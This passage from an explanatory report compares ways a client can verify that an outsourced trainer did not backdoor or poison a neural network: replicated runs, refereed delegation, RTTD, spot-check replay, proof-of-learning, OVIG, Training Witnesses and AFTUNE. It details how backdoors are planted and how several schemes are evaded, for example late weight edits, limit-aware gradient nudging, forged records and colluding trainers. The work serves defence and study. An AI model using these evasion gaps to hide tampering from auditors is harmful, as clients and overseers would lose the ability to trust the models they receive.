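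The objection is weaker for running finished models. Cankaya found that popular software for running them already gives identical results under fixed conditions, except in a few operations where threads add their results in the order they finish. Making results independent of how many queries the GPU processes together reduced speed by about 20% in one implementation, though Cankaya cites a claim by the Chinese company DeepSeek that its own version loses very little speed. Training is harder to make repeatable because more of its standard operations vary by default and a single mismatch affects every later step.

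Open-1B shows that a determined company can make a whole training system reproducible. But Gensyn wrote much of that system, and RepOps is proprietary, so a checker would have to place some trust in Gensyn's code.

The road-sign company is in a better position than a client with a large language model. Its network may well fit on one GPU and train at 32-bit precision, and it can freeze the software for a single job rather than for a whole data centre. It has three main options:

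| Method | Who can repeat the run | Main cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of GPU, with deterministic settings | Anyone with that GPU and the same software | Some speed | Few possible auditors |
| Fixed-order arithmetic | Anyone with a supported processor | 67% to 374% more time for full training at 32-bit; 5 to 7 times the time for Open-1B | The trainer has to use the chosen library |
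| Rounding log | Anyone with a GPU whose results stay within the assumed limit | 1.2 to 1.4 times the training time, plus up to about 100 MB of log per step in the tests | Needs higher-precision training, and the auditor has to check the log |

If the company already has an auditor with the same type of GPU as the trainer, the first option is the cheapest. Otherwise, fixed-order arithmetic is probably better, because it lets the company pick an auditor later and leaves the trainer no rounding decisions. The company has to choose before training starts, because an auditor can't reconstruct the order of the trainer's additions from the finished weights.

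## Giving the same job to several trainers

If two honest runs of the road-sign order produce identical weights, the company can check one trainer by hiring another for the same job. Each trainer sends the hash of its final weights. If the hashes match, either both trainers followed the order or both departed from it in the same way. If they differ, at least one trainer is at fault, and the company has to work out which.

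### Majority voting

The simplest rule is to hire three trainers and accept any result that at least two of them return. If at least two are honest, the company always accepts the honest result. If each trainer independently has a 10% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least two are dishonest is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. If two dishonest trainers return the same bad weights, the company accepts those weights. If they return different ones, no two results match and the company accepts none.

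The company pays for three runs to get this protection. It can't save money by hiring only two trainers, because if their two models disagree, the vote is tied.

### One honest trainer is enough

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) shows that a client with little computing power can get the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest. If each trainer has the same 10% chance of being dishonest, the company would be at risk 1% of the time with two trainers and 0.1% with three.

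The method, called refereed delegation, relies on both trainers starting with the same weights. If they end with different weights, there must be a step where their weights first differ, and at least one of them did that step wrongly. A referee can tell who did it wrongly by repeating only that step, and the client can be the referee.

To find the step where the two trainers diverge in a job of 100,000 steps, the referee can ask both for the hash of their state at step 50,000. If the hashes match, the dispute lies in the second half of the run; otherwise, there is one in the first half. The referee then asks about the middle of that half, and so on. This takes 17 halvings, since 16 can handle only 65,536 steps.

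A dishonest trainer can lie about its intermediate states, but lying only changes which step the referee examines. The trainer's account still begins at the agreed weights and ends at the disputed weights, so it must contain a false step.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum built a prototype for ordinary Windows programs and tested it on commercial cloud servers. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), also describes a method that handles a restricted class of computations with only one round of questions. *Refereed Learning*, by Canetti and colleagues, extends the same idea to choosing between two finished models.

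### Merkle trees

The referee can use the root of a Merkle tree to detect whether a trainer later changes its account of the training, without storing every checkpoint. With eight checkpoints, the trainer hashes each one, combines the eight hashes in pairs into four, the four into two, and the two into the root, which it sends to the referee.

If the referee later asks for checkpoint 3, the trainer sends the file and three hashes: the hash of checkpoint 4, the combined hash of checkpoints 1 and 2, and the combined hash of checkpoints 5 to 8. The referee hashes the file, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the root. This check, called a membership proof, works because a different file would not lead to the same root.

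The proof grows by only one hash each time the number of items doubles. For 100,000 items it takes 17 hashes, or 544 bytes.

Two trainers can also use their trees to find where their records diverge. If the roots differ, they compare the two hashes just below each root. If the left-hand hashes differ, they continue down the left branch, and otherwise down the right. They repeat this until they reach the first item on which they disagree.

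### Verde: finding the step

A neural network's state is much larger than that of most ordinary programs, and a single training step can be too much work for a referee with little computing power. *Verde*, by Arun and colleagues, adapts refereed delegation to address both problems. It first finds the training step where two trainers' results diverge, then the operation within that step.

Binary search works well for programs whose state can be checked at any moment, but hashing a large network's state after every step is slow. Arun and colleagues found that one hash took about 15 seconds for a language model with 8 billion weights, which over 100,000 steps would add up to more than 17 days on one processor. The trainers in their scheme therefore save and hash only a few checkpoints during the run. If there is a dispute, they go back to the last agreed checkpoint and repeat the disputed segment,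 hashing more often.

Suppose trainers A and B both do the road-sign job, and B first departs from the order at step 37,412. Each round divides the disputed stretch into about 20 segments:

1. During the original run, both trainers save a checkpoint every 5,000 steps. Their hashes match at step 35,000 and differ at 40,000.
2. Both repeat those 5,000 steps and send a hash every 250 steps. They agree at 37,250 and differ at 37,500.
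3. Both repeat those 250 steps and send a hash every 13 steps. They agree at 37,406 and differ at 37,419.
4. Both repeat those 13 steps and send a hash after each one. They agree after step 37,411 and differ after 37,412.

Each trainer has repeated 5,263 steps, or about 5.3% of the job. With N segments per round, the repeated share is 1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ and so on, which is under 6% when N is 20. The next table shows the trade-off for the road-sign job, where a full checkpoint takes up 276 megabytes.

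| Segments per round | Rounds | Steps each trainer may have to repeat | Checkpoints saved during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | Up to about 100,000 | 0.6 GB |
| 20 | 4 | 5,263 | 5.5 GB |
| 100 | 3 | 1,010 | 28 GB |

The company already requires 100 checkpoints in its order, so it might as well use 100 segments. The messages are tiny, since 100 hashes take up 3.2 kilobytes.

### Verde: finding the operation

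The referee could now repeat step 37,412 itself, but it would need a full checkpoint and enough memory to run the whole network. *Verde* avoids this by treating the step as a list of operations in a fixed order. The list includes producing the network's answers, working out the corrections, and updating the weights and the optimiser state.

Both trainers rerun the step and write a record for each operation. Each record lists the operation, where its inputs come from, where its outputs go, and the hash of every input and output. The trainers hash each record and send the referee the list of hashes.

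The referee first checks that each list matches the checkpoint the trainer has already committed to. It can do this because a checkpoint's hash in *Verde* is the root of a Merkle tree built from the records of the latest step, so a list changed after the commitment would give the wrong root. The referee then finds the first record on which the trainers differ and asks both to show it in full.

| What differs in the two records | What the referee does | How B might have caused it |
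|---|---|---|
| The operation or its connections | Compares both records with the network the client specified | B added an extra term to the loss |
| The hash of an input | Traces the input to its source | B put stickered photographs in the batch |
| The hash of an output | Recomputes the operation | B reused an old result to save work |

In the second case, the input may come from an earlier operation. The trainers agree on every earlier record, so the referee looks up the output hash in that operation's record and sees which trainer copied it correctly. If the input is a weight from the starting checkpoint, the referee asks for a membership proof, which only the honest trainer can give. If the input is a batch of photographs, the company can hash the correct batch from its own copies.

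Only the third case requires the referee to do any of the network's arithmetic. Arun and colleagues estimate that a single operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. If that is still too much, the referee can divide the operation further.

*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) gives an example of such a division for matrix multiplication. The challenger picks one entry of the result it says is wrong and lists the running total after each product in that entry's sum. The other party must then point to a running total that doesn't follow from the one before. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications, but the referee has to check only one multiplication and one addition.

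With more than two trainers, the referee settles the disputes in pairs. If any trainer is honest, its result survives every comparison and the referee proves the other results wrong.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that dispute protocols of this kind require honest runs to match exactly. If A and B were both honest but rounded differently, the referee would find the first rounding difference and blame one of them. *Verde* therefore uses RepOps's fixed-order arithmetic. *TAO* (2025) instead gives each operation its own tolerance and looks for the first difference that exceeds it. The referee then compares the disputed operation with a theoretical limit on rounding error or, if that limit is too loose, asks a committee to vote. The survey describes this method for running finished models, where small errors don't build up over thousands of training steps.

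### Calling in an auditor

The company may prefer to pay for a second run only when it has doubts about the first. Srivastava and colleagues propose an arrangement for this, adapted from Teutsch and Reitwießner's "verification game". The company takes the delivered model to an auditor, and the trainer has to give the auditor the settings, the randomness and the rounding log. The auditor repeats the whole training run and builds a Merkle tree of its own checkpoints. If its root matches the trainer's, the trainer passes. Otherwise, the two search for the first checkpoint on which they disagree.

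A judge with little computing power can then repeat the disputed stretch of training and penalise whichever party was wrong. This protects the trainer from false accusations by an auditor. A trainer that refuses to reveal part of its tree within a set time fails the audit.

The client may use several auditors, and one honest auditor is enough to expose a bad run. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that two competing training companies could audit each other. But a trainer that is fine-tuning a secret model has to find an auditor it trusts with the weights.

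A well-made backdoor gives the company no grounds for suspicion, so the company should not wait for any before ordering an audit. It should have the model audited before using it in a car or, if it buys many models, have some of them audited at random. It also has to wait for the result. *Game of Coding* (2026) notes that systems that accept results unless somebody objects often allow several days for objections. An auditor with hardware like the trainer's would need about as long as the original job took.

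### Will the second trainer do the work?

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum assume that at least one server is honest. Teutsch and Reitwießner reject this assumption for an open network of anonymous participants. They doubt that anyone in such a network would reliably spend computing time on checks without a reason to.

Paying checkers doesn't ensure that they look for errors. A checker paid for each check can report that everything is fine without looking, and one paid only for finding errors will stop looking if errors are rare. TrueBit therefore requires the person doing the work to submit a wrong answer on purpose about once in every thousand tasks. Nobody else knows which answers are wrong, and a checker that finds one wins a large prize. The TrueBit paper estimates that funding the prizes and the disputes would cost 5 to 50 times as much as the task itself.

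The road-sign company has an easier problem because it pays its second trainer to deliver a model. But if that trainer learned the first one's result, it could still copy it. The company should keep each trainer's hash secret until it has received the other's, and ideally shouldn't tell either trainer who the other is. It could also test an auditor by giving it a record with a deliberate mistake.

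### When all the trainers are wrong

If A and B agree to plant the same backdoor, their hashes match and no dispute begins. On a compute market, the company might unknowingly hire the same person twice under two names.

If A and B are both dishonest but haven't coordinated, their weights will differ. The referee will catch one and accept the other's result without showing that it is correct. The company would at least know that one of its trainers cheated, which is a good reason to order a third run.

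Honest trainers may also share a fault. Arun and colleagues give the example of two trainers that use the same outside data centre. An intruder there could alter both runs in the same way. This could also happen if both installed the same corrupted software library.

Shared faults can remove most of the benefit of a second trainer. Suppose each trainer has a 1% chance of delivering a bad model. If the causes are independent, the chance that both do is 0.01%. If half of each trainer's risk comes from a data centre they share, the chance that both do is about 0.5%, or 50 times as high. The company should choose trainers with different owners and data centres, and with different hardware if its chosen software allows that.

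### Comparing models that don't match exactly

Many commercial providers will not install special arithmetic libraries for one customer. Jia and colleagues designed a method, RTTD (Replicate Training To Detect), that works when honest runs differ. It assumes that honestly trained models will behave more like one another than like a backdoored model.

The client divides the job into sub-runs, each a fixed number of training steps. One provider, the primary server, does all of them and returns the weights after each. The client picks some sub-runs at random and sends copies of them to other providers, which start from the same weights. It then measures the distance between every pair of returned models.

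The main experiments used 16 servers, eight of them honest. The 16 servers form 120 pairs, and 28 of these consist of two honest servers. The client doesn't know which pairs those are, so it sorts all 120 distances and looks for the 28 consecutive ones that vary least. It treats these as the normal distances between honest models. An honest primary server should be at a normal distance from the seven other honest servers. The client therefore uses a standard statistical test to look for seven distances that fit among the primary server's 15. If it finds none, it concludes that the primary server cheated.

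Comparing the models' weights directly would be risky, since a malicious server can keep its changes to them small by lowering its learning rate. Jia and colleagues instead use a measure called Zest, which compares the models' behaviour. Zest covers up parts of some reference pictures, records how each model's outputs change, and summarises each model's results as a list of numbers. Two models are close if their lists are similar.

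The eight malicious servers each used a different image backdoor. Three had *BadNets* triggers (a white square, a white stripe and a coloured flag). The other five used slight warping, reduced colour depth, a trigger partly hidden during training, and two versions of a trigger generated by a second neural network.

Over 15 runs with different data and settings, RTTD correctly classified 239 of 240 servers, or 99.6%. The paper's abstract describes this figure as the share of malicious providers identified, but the published test results suggest that RTTD caught all 120 malicious servers and wrongly flagged one honest server. In a smaller test with language classifiers, it correctly classified all five servers, including two malicious ones.

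The 99.6% accuracy comes mainly from sub-runs in the middle of training. At the start, when the weights are random, honest models differed more and accuracy was only 74.0%. Jia and colleagues think this matters little because later training tends to erase an early backdoor, as they confirmed for one image network. Other researchers have since built language-model backdoors that survive later fine-tuning, so a client shouldn't rely too heavily on later training to remove one. Raising the learning rate tenfold also made honest models differ more and made detection harder.

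Jia and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the method and trained their backdoored models to imitate a clean one on partly covered pictures. These models moved closer to the honest group but stayed outside it. In 2026, however, Su and colleagues bypassed RTTD with a different attack in at least one setting. Zest works only for classifiers, so a client ordering a chatbot would need another measure of distance.

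### How many servers RTTD needs

Jia and colleagues needed about six honest servers to keep accuracy above 95%, whether the total was eight or 22. With five servers, they replaced the statistical test with a simpler outlier rule. This rule made no mistakes, but they had chosen its threshold after seeing these results.

With three servers, two of them honest, there is only one distance between honest models, so the client has no group to look for. Jia and colleagues avoided this problem by sending the same sub-run to each server five times, as if there were 15 servers. RTTD then found the malicious server, even though all five of its models had the same backdoor.

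This worked because most of the 15 models came from honest servers. RTTD normally assumes that malicious servers don't collude and that each uses its own backdoor, which scatters their models. If they all use the same backdoor, their models form a tight group too. Once that group is as large as the honest one, the client may mistake it for normal behaviour and accuse the honest servers.

A replicated sub-run also shows only what happened during that sub-run. If the model already had a backdoor at the start, honest servers pass the test and the backdoor remains. For an attacker that needs to cheat in only one sub-run, the chance that the client checks it is

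m · k / T

where m is the number of replicated sub-runs, k is the number of steps in each and T is the total number of steps. With n servers, the extra training comes to m · k · (n − 1) steps.

Suppose the road-sign company divides its 100,000 steps into 100 equal sub-runs and replicates 10 of them across eight servers. This adds 70,000 steps, or 70% of the original job, and gives the company a 10% chance of checking any particular sub-run. If the attacker has to cheat in ten sub-runs, the company has a 67% chance of checking at least one of them. With three servers running five copies each, every checked sub-run needs 14 extra computations, so replicating ten would add 140% of the original job.

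### What replication costs

| Method | Who must be honest | Extra training for the road-sign job | Must honest runs match exactly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, three trainers | Two of the three | 200% | Yes |
| *Verde*, two trainers | One of the two | 100%, plus about 5% for each trainer in a dispute | Yes |
| Audit on request | One auditor | None without an audit, about 100% with one | Yes |
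| RTTD, eight servers, 10 of 100 sub-runs | About six of the eight | 70% | No |

The first three figures don't include the cost of making runs match. With the slowdowns that Arun and colleagues measured for RepOps, two full training runs would cost 3.3 to 9.5 times as much as one ordinary run. If both trainers use the same type of GPU and deterministic settings, the total should be closer to twice the ordinary cost.

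For the road-sign company, *Verde* looks like better value than RTTD. It costs somewhat more than the 70% in the example, but it covers every step and needs only one honest trainer. RTTD is more useful to a client that can't get exact matches or wants to try several providers on a small job before choosing one. A provider that behaves well in the trial may still cheat later.

Every method here also requires the client to share its data with more companies. A second trainer gets all 50,000 photographs. RTTD may not reduce this sharing much, because a sub-run of 1,000 steps with 100 photographs each goes through the whole set twice, so each of the eight servers would need all the data. A sub-run of 100 steps would use at most 10,000 photographs, but the client would have to exchange weights with the servers more often. Sharing road-sign photographs may do no harm, but a hospital might not be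 allowed to send patient records to a second company, let alone seven more.

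## Spot-checking the trainer's own record of the run

The road-sign company can avoid paying for a second full run if its one trainer keeps a record and an auditor replays part of it. The order already requires a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divides the run into 100 intervals. When training ends, the trainer commits to all the checkpoints with the root of a Merkle tree. The company then picks ten intervals at random, and the trainer hands over the checkpoints at both ends of each. For each interval, the auditor starts from the earlier checkpoint, runs the 1,000 specified steps and compares the result with the later checkpoint.

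This adds about 10% to the computing instead of 100%. The trainer sends at most 20 checkpoints, or 5.5 gigabytes. The company may even be able to afford to run the replay itself, in which case no second firm sees its photographs.

### What ten checks out of 100 can catch

Suppose the trainer departed from the order in k of the N intervals, the auditor replays q of them, and replaying a bad interval always reveals the problem. The chance of catching the trainer is

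1 − C(N − k, q) / C(N, q)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If the trainer changed one interval, this is q/N, or 10%. If it changed 20, the chance that all ten checks land on the 80 honest intervals is (80/100) · (79/99) · … · (71/91), or 9.5%, so the auditor catches it about 90% of the time.

| Intervals changed | 10 checked | 20 checked | 50 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
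| 1 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | 42% | 68% | 97% |
| 10 | 67% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 90% | 99% | almost 100% |

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) compared a formula of this kind with real runs of small networks. Their cheating trainer did the first part of the training and fabricated the rest of the record. With ten segments checked and 10% of the run fabricated, the formula predicts that at most 35% of cheating runs will pass, but between 31% and 49% did, depending on the type of network. With 30% fabricated, 2% to 4% passed, and with half fabricated, none did.

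The formula holds only if the trainer commits to the whole run before learning which intervals the auditor will check. SciCheck saves storage by having the trainer commit after each pass through the data and then delete the checkpoints the auditor doesn't request. But if the trainer knows there will be ten checks and has already seen ten, it can fabricate the rest of the run without being caught. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest deciding at random, separately for each segment, whether to check it. The road-sign company can instead have its trainer keep all 100 checkpoints until training is over.

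Each interval also has to end with the weights that start the next, and the last has to end with the delivered model. Otherwise a trainer could commit to an honest run and deliver a model from a different one. Nguyen and colleagues note that their protocol does not yet require this, although comparing the hashes would be enough.

### A short change near the end

Spot checks are least likely to catch a trainer that cheats in only one interval. A trainer that cheats to save computing gains little this way, because skipping one interval saves only 1% of the work. But a trainer can insert a backdoor within one interval by editing the weights directly, as Hong and colleagues did. In the SciCheck experiments, the auditor would have had a 1.5% to 12% chance of checking the one segment with such a change.

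A late change also leaves less honest training to weaken the backdoor. The company could respond by always replaying the last ten intervals, plus ten random ones from the first 90. The trainer would then have to insert the backdoor earlier, accept an 11% chance of being caught, and hope that the backdoor survives at least 10,000 honest steps, which some backdoors designed to last might well do.

If one of 100 intervals was changed and the auditor doesn't know which, the auditor would need to replay 95 of them to have a 95% chance of catching the change. Spot-checking would therefore save the company little compared with replaying all 100.

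### Deposits and penalties

A client can make up for a low chance of detection with a high penalty. In OVIG, the audit scheme by Su and colleagues, the trainer puts down a deposit before the job. If any checked interval fails, it loses the deposit and its payment. Let R be the payment, L the deposit, p the chance that the audit catches a cheat, and f the chance that it wrongly fails an honest trainer. If cheating saves S in computing and brings in V from elsewhere when it succeeds, honest work pays better as long as

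(p − f)(R + L) > S + (1 − p)V

Suppose the road-sign company pays $12,000 for a job that costs the trainer $10,000 in computing, and f is 0.5%, the value Su and colleagues use. A trainer that skips 20 intervals saves $2,000 and has a 90% chance of being caught. Even without a deposit, the left side is about $10,800, so the threat of losing the payment is enough.

Suppose somebody offers the trainer $100,000 for a backdoor that needs one interval. With p at 10%, the deposit would have to exceed $935,000. No trainer would put that down for a $12,000 job. A deposit also wouldn't deter an intruder or a disloyal employee.

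### Proof-of-learning and the room for error

Research on replaying part of a training record grew out of disputes over model ownership. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues, some of whom later developed RTTD, proposed "proof-of-learning", in which people prove that a model is theirs by showing that they did the work of training it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) says the scheme only had to withstand forgers who use less computing than the original training took. A hired trainer who wants to plant a backdoor may be willing to use more.

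The record consists of intermediate weights, the batches used between them and the other details needed for a replay. A checker repeats selected stretches and accepts them if the results are close enough to the recorded weights. In a later version of the test, "close enough" means that this ratio is below a set limit:

distance between the replayed and recorded end weights / average distance the two moved from the start

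If the original run and the replay both moved about 10 units and finished 0.5 apart, the ratio is 5%. The limit on this ratio can't be zero, because honest runs on different hardware drift apart, and forgers have found ways to exploit that allowance. Zhang and colleagues (2022) constructed training data that made the replay pass close to checkpoints they had chosen in advance. Fang and colleagues (2023) falsified a modest share of the checkpoints, which a checker with a small budget would probably miss. Longer intervals between checkpoints give forgers more room, because honest drift builds up and the limit has to be looser.

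The limit can become very loose. For the image classifier in SciCheck, whose GPU operations were not exactly repeatable, the limits ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 (measured with a slightly simpler ratio). At 0.84, a segment could end far from where honest training would have taken it and still pass. In one cheating run, the auditor drew the segment in which the trainer had stopped working after 35 of 50 steps. The run passed because the ratio was 0.58, below the limit of 0.65.

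A client that supplies its own data is less exposed to forged training examples, because it can check the hash of each batch against its own copy. When the trainer chooses the data, Choi and colleagues derive the random seed from the dataset. Changing one example then changes the starting weights and the batch order, so the trainer can't design forged examples for weights it knows in advance.

### Checks without replay

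Choi and colleagues also tried to find a test cheap enough to apply to every interval. They noticed that a language model is unusually good at predicting a piece of text just after training on it, and that this advantage then fades. They measure it as

memorisation of an example = average loss on held-out examples − loss on that example

At each checkpoint, the examples the trainer claims to have just used should show the largest rise in this score. The test can also put an upper limit on how many of those examples the trainer secretly left out. The checker finds the score change that 10% of held-out examples fall below. If the trainer had used none of the declared examples, about 10% of them should fall below it too. If only 2% do, the trainer skipped at most about a fifth of the interval's data.

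The effect appeared in GPT-2 and in the Pythia family of language models, and was clearer in a larger Pythia model than in a smaller one. The checks and some replay together required as little as 1.3% of the computing used for the original run.

This test is badly suited to finding backdoors, because a trainer can use all the declared data, add some of its own, and still produce a model that has memorized the declared examples. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) tested the method against undeclared additions and found that it could not reliably detect them.

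SciCheck has a different check that needs no replay. The trainer reports statistics about the correction at each step, such as its size and how consistently it points in one direction, and a program compares them with those from the checker's own run. This catches some crude tampering. If the trainer flips the sign of a randomly chosen 30% of the correction's entries, the measure of consistency should fall to (1 − 0.6)², or 16%, of its value in honest training. But a trainer that copied statistics from genuine training and added a little noise was almost impossible to tell from an honest one. SciCheck's results came mostly from the replayed segments. The checker's own run also brings the total computation for checking to between 1.5 and 2.3 times that of retraining the model.

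### Comparing gradients instead of weights

OVIG is for clients that can't get exactly repeatable runs but want a tighter limit than proof-of-learning allows. A committee replays the chosen intervals and compares gradients, which have one entry for each weight in training. For each interval, a committee member takes these steps:

1. It replays the interval from the trainer's starting checkpoint, which gives it its own end weights to compare with the trainer's.
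2. It calculates the gradient at both sets of end weights, using the same batch.
3. It sorts the differences between matching entries by size and reads off 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the largest difference of all.
4. It accepts the interval if every percentile is within its limit, for both absolute and relative differences.

Before the job begins, the client or someone it trusts sets the limits by replaying a short honest run on several types of GPU, recording the largest differences and multiplying them by three. Su and colleagues used ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD.

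Percentiles reveal changes that may barely affect a single overall distance. Suppose a gradient has a million entries and ordinary hardware differences put each one off by 0.001, for an overall distance of 1. If one entry is off by 0.5, the distance rises only to about 1.12, although that entry is 500 times as far off as the rest. To save time, the committee can check a random sample of entries. Sampling 200,000 out of 25 million made this part of the check about 200 times as fast, but a sample of that size has only a 0.8% chance of including any particular entry.

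OVIG caught every interval in which Su and colleagues took a shortcut or altered the input data, and rejected no honest intervals in those tests. The differences in the caught intervals were typically hundreds to millions of times the limit. Su and colleagues then simulated a trainer that knows the limits and stays within them. It chose 100 predictions that were easy to change and, during 100 training steps, pushed the model towards the wrong answers as hard as the check allowed. Because all these runs pass the check by design, the attack success rate here is the share of those predictions that changed.

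| Check the trainer had to pass | Predictions changed in Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| Memorisation test (Choi and colleagues) | 86% |
| RTTD with seven servers | 64% |
| Distance between weights, one-step intervals | 0% |
| Distance between weights, 2,000-step intervals | 100% |
| OVIG, one-step or 2,000-step intervals | 0% |

Su and colleagues built their own simplified versions of the rival checks, so the comparison may be a little unfair. The attack changes particular predictions rather than installing a trigger. Under OVIG, 100 steps moved the chosen answers' scores by 0.0000034 on average, compared with 0.618 with no check. A real run gives the trainer many more steps. If the effect grew in proportion, it would reach about 0.03 over a million steps, but nobody seems to have tested this.

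### What OVIG costs and leaves out

OVIG adds 14.3% to the computing when a committee of five checks 5% of intervals, not counting the work of setting the limits. Checking 10% adds 28.4%. Su and colleagues calculated these figures for a million-step job that trains only 25 million of Qwen3-4B's weights. The optimiser keeps no running averages, which makes the checkpoints smaller. The trainer stores about 46 gigabytes, compared with about 90 terabytes if it kept a checkpoint after every step. The 5% audit costs about $6 and requires a deposit of about $493.

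The perfect detection rate applies only to intervals that the committee replays. The 5% audit covers 25 of 500 intervals, so it misses a change in a single interval 95% of the time.

Honest trainers could also fail the audit. When Su and colleagues set limits using one dataset of maths problems and applied them to honest training on general instructions, 1.1% of the intervals exceeded the limits. At that rate, if failures are independent, an honest trainer with 25 checked intervals would fail the audit and lose its deposit 24% of the time. Setting limits with the job's own data should avoid most of these failures, but a client that changes its data, software or settings needs to measure honest drift again.

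OVIG doesn't cover attacks aimed at the optimiser state. It also assumes that most committee members and whoever set the limits are honest, and that the trainer will do whatever pays best. The committee sees the training data, so the scheme wouldn't suit the hospital with patient records.

### Recording every step

Training Witnesses moves the replay onto the trainer's own machine. A separate program runs alongside the training and writes a record of each step. The record includes hashes of the batch and the optimiser state, and a "sketch" of the weights before and after the step. After each record, the program makes a random draw that the trainer can't predict, and with 1% probability it repeats the step from the saved state and compares the results. The client, or anyone else, can later check the finished record on an ordinary processor.

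The program makes a sketch by multiplying each table of weights by a fixed, much narrower table and hashing the result. This is quick enough to do at every step. A trainer that swaps the weights between two steps can keep the sketch the same only if the multiplication cancels out the changes, and Liu and Sharma prove that such changes can't be confined to a few weights. They also used their knowledge of the fixed table to try to build a harmful model with the same sketch as an honest one, but the sketch revealed every attempt.

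With 1% of steps replayed, a single altered step has about a 1% chance of being checked. The chance of checking at least one altered step rises to 63% if there are 100 and 95% if there are 300. Poisoning a model through its data usually takes many steps, and in the tests the system detected poisoning on that scale almost every time. It also detected undeclared additions, which the memorisation test mostly missed. A quick edit to the weights, recorded as a normal step, would probably go undetected.

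The system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11% for a language model with 2 billion weights on two GPUs. This setting is favourable because the GPUs spend time exchanging data, and the program can do some of its work while they wait. A job on one busy GPU, like the road-sign order, might slow down more.

The trainer controls the machine, so it could try to rewrite the program that records the run. Liu and Sharma scramble the program to make it hard to read or alter, and describe this protection as an engineering assumption. The trainer can study the program for as long as it likes, and if it extracted the secret keys, it could presumably sign a record of a run that never happened. The formal guarantee assumes something stronger than scrambling, such as a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly. The 1.19 figure was measured on the faster, scrambled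 version, so the client doesn't get the proven security at that speed.

The road-sign company would also have to check which training code the record refers to. Replay shows that the trainer kept using the code it declared, and a verifier can accept the record without seeing that code. If the declared loss function contained a hidden second objective, every replayed step would still match.

### Auditing a model the client cannot see

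AFTUNE, a system by Jin and colleagues, replays parts of a hosted fine-tuning run in protected hardware. This hardware has too little memory for a whole large model, so AFTUNE divides the run into blocks by layer as well as by time. One block might cover four neighbouring layers for eight steps. The provider records what passes between groups of layers at every step, and the weights and optimiser state at the start and end of each group of steps. The hardware can then replay any block by itself.

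The finer division helps an attacker who changes only a few layers, because the change touches fewer blocks. Jin and colleagues calculated the chance of catching various attacks on a language model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on 2,048 examples.

| What the provider did | Blocks checked | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped 25% of the steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
| Replaced 10% of the examples | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
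| Replaced 10% of the examples | 10% of the blocks that receive the data | 97.8% |
| Changed 10% of the weights at one step | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

The client is more likely to catch poisoned data if it checks only the blocks where data enter the network. It cannot narrow its checks this way for edited weights, because any group of layers could contain the edit. Jin and colleagues recommend choosing the blocks after training ends, because a provider that sees checks during training could learn which blocks the client tends to choose.

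Recording added 11% to 36% to the training time of the two language models tested, and 25% to 83% to that of two image models. Storage may be a bigger obstacle. The record for a model with 14 billion weights took up 179 gigabytes for every 2,048 examples, even with the largest blocks tested. At that rate, three passes over 100,000 examples would need about 26 terabytes.

AFTUNE accepts small numerical differences, so Jin and colleagues tested whether an attacker could hide harmful changes to the weights within that tolerance. The changes that worked were orders of magnitude larger than the differences that arise without tampering. However, in checks of the finished model's answers, the numerical differences from 16-bit arithmetic could still hide an attack, so Jin and colleagues recommend at least 32-bit.

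### What the client has to trust

The published tests of all four 2026 schemes come from the teams that designed them.

| Scheme | What the client has to trust | Largest model in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| OVIG | Most of the committee, and whoever set the limits | 4 billion weights, with up to about 1 billion trained |
| Training Witnesses | A scrambled program on the trainer's machine | 2 billion weights |
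| SciCheck | The person doing the checking | 500,000 weights |
| AFTUNE | Protected hardware at the provider, and a published hash of the base model | 14 billion weights |

SciCheck's tests also didn't include forgers who design their records to pass a replay, which is how earlier proof-of-learning schemes failed.

The road-sign company doesn't need these tolerances if it orders an exactly repeatable run. Checking ten intervals is reasonable protection against a trainer that skimps on the work, but for a model that will help to drive cars, the company should have all 100 replayed. Each interval starts from its own checkpoint, so ten machines could replay ten intervals each and finish in about a tenth of the time the training took.

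## Asking for a cryptographic proof or trusted hardware

Most of the checks so far require someone with a powerful enough machine to repeat at least part of the training. The road-sign company could instead ask the trainer for evidence that can be checked without repeating any of it. The trainer could send a cryptographic proof along with the weights, or train on a processor that signs a report of the program it ran. Producing a proof requires an enormous amount of extra computing. Signed reports require far less, but they are worthless if the trainer can extract the processor's secret key.

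### What the trainer proves

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) sets out what a proof of this kind should cover. The public inputs are a hash of the starting weights, a commitment to the dataset, and a description of the training program, including the loss, the optimiser, the learning rates, the number format and the rule for random seeds. The trainer delivers the final weights, or their hash, with a proof that it knows a series of states w₁, w₂, … such that

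wₜ₊₁ = Step(wₜ, batchₜ) for every training step t

The first state has to match the agreed starting weights, the batches have to come from the committed data, and the last state has to be the delivered model. The road-sign company can compute the commitments to the starting weights and the data from its own files. It should also choose the seed, to rule out the random-features attack.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, require completeness and soundness, as in PAC verification. Here, an honest trainer can always get a true claim accepted, and a false claim has only a negligible chance. They also require two other properties:

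- Zero knowledge: the checker learns nothing except that the claim is true.
- Succinctness: the proof's size and the time needed to check it grow more slowly than the computation itself.

The road-sign company supplied the data and receives the weights, so it doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof. Zero knowledge is necessary when a provider fine-tunes a secret model, and most research has focused on trainers that have information to keep secret.

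### Turning a training step into arithmetic

These proof systems work with whole numbers and allow only addition and multiplication, with results wrapping around at a very large prime number. Most of a training step consists of long sums of products, which suit this format. The main tool for checking them is the sumcheck protocol.

For example, suppose f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy and the trainer claims that the values of f at the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 11.

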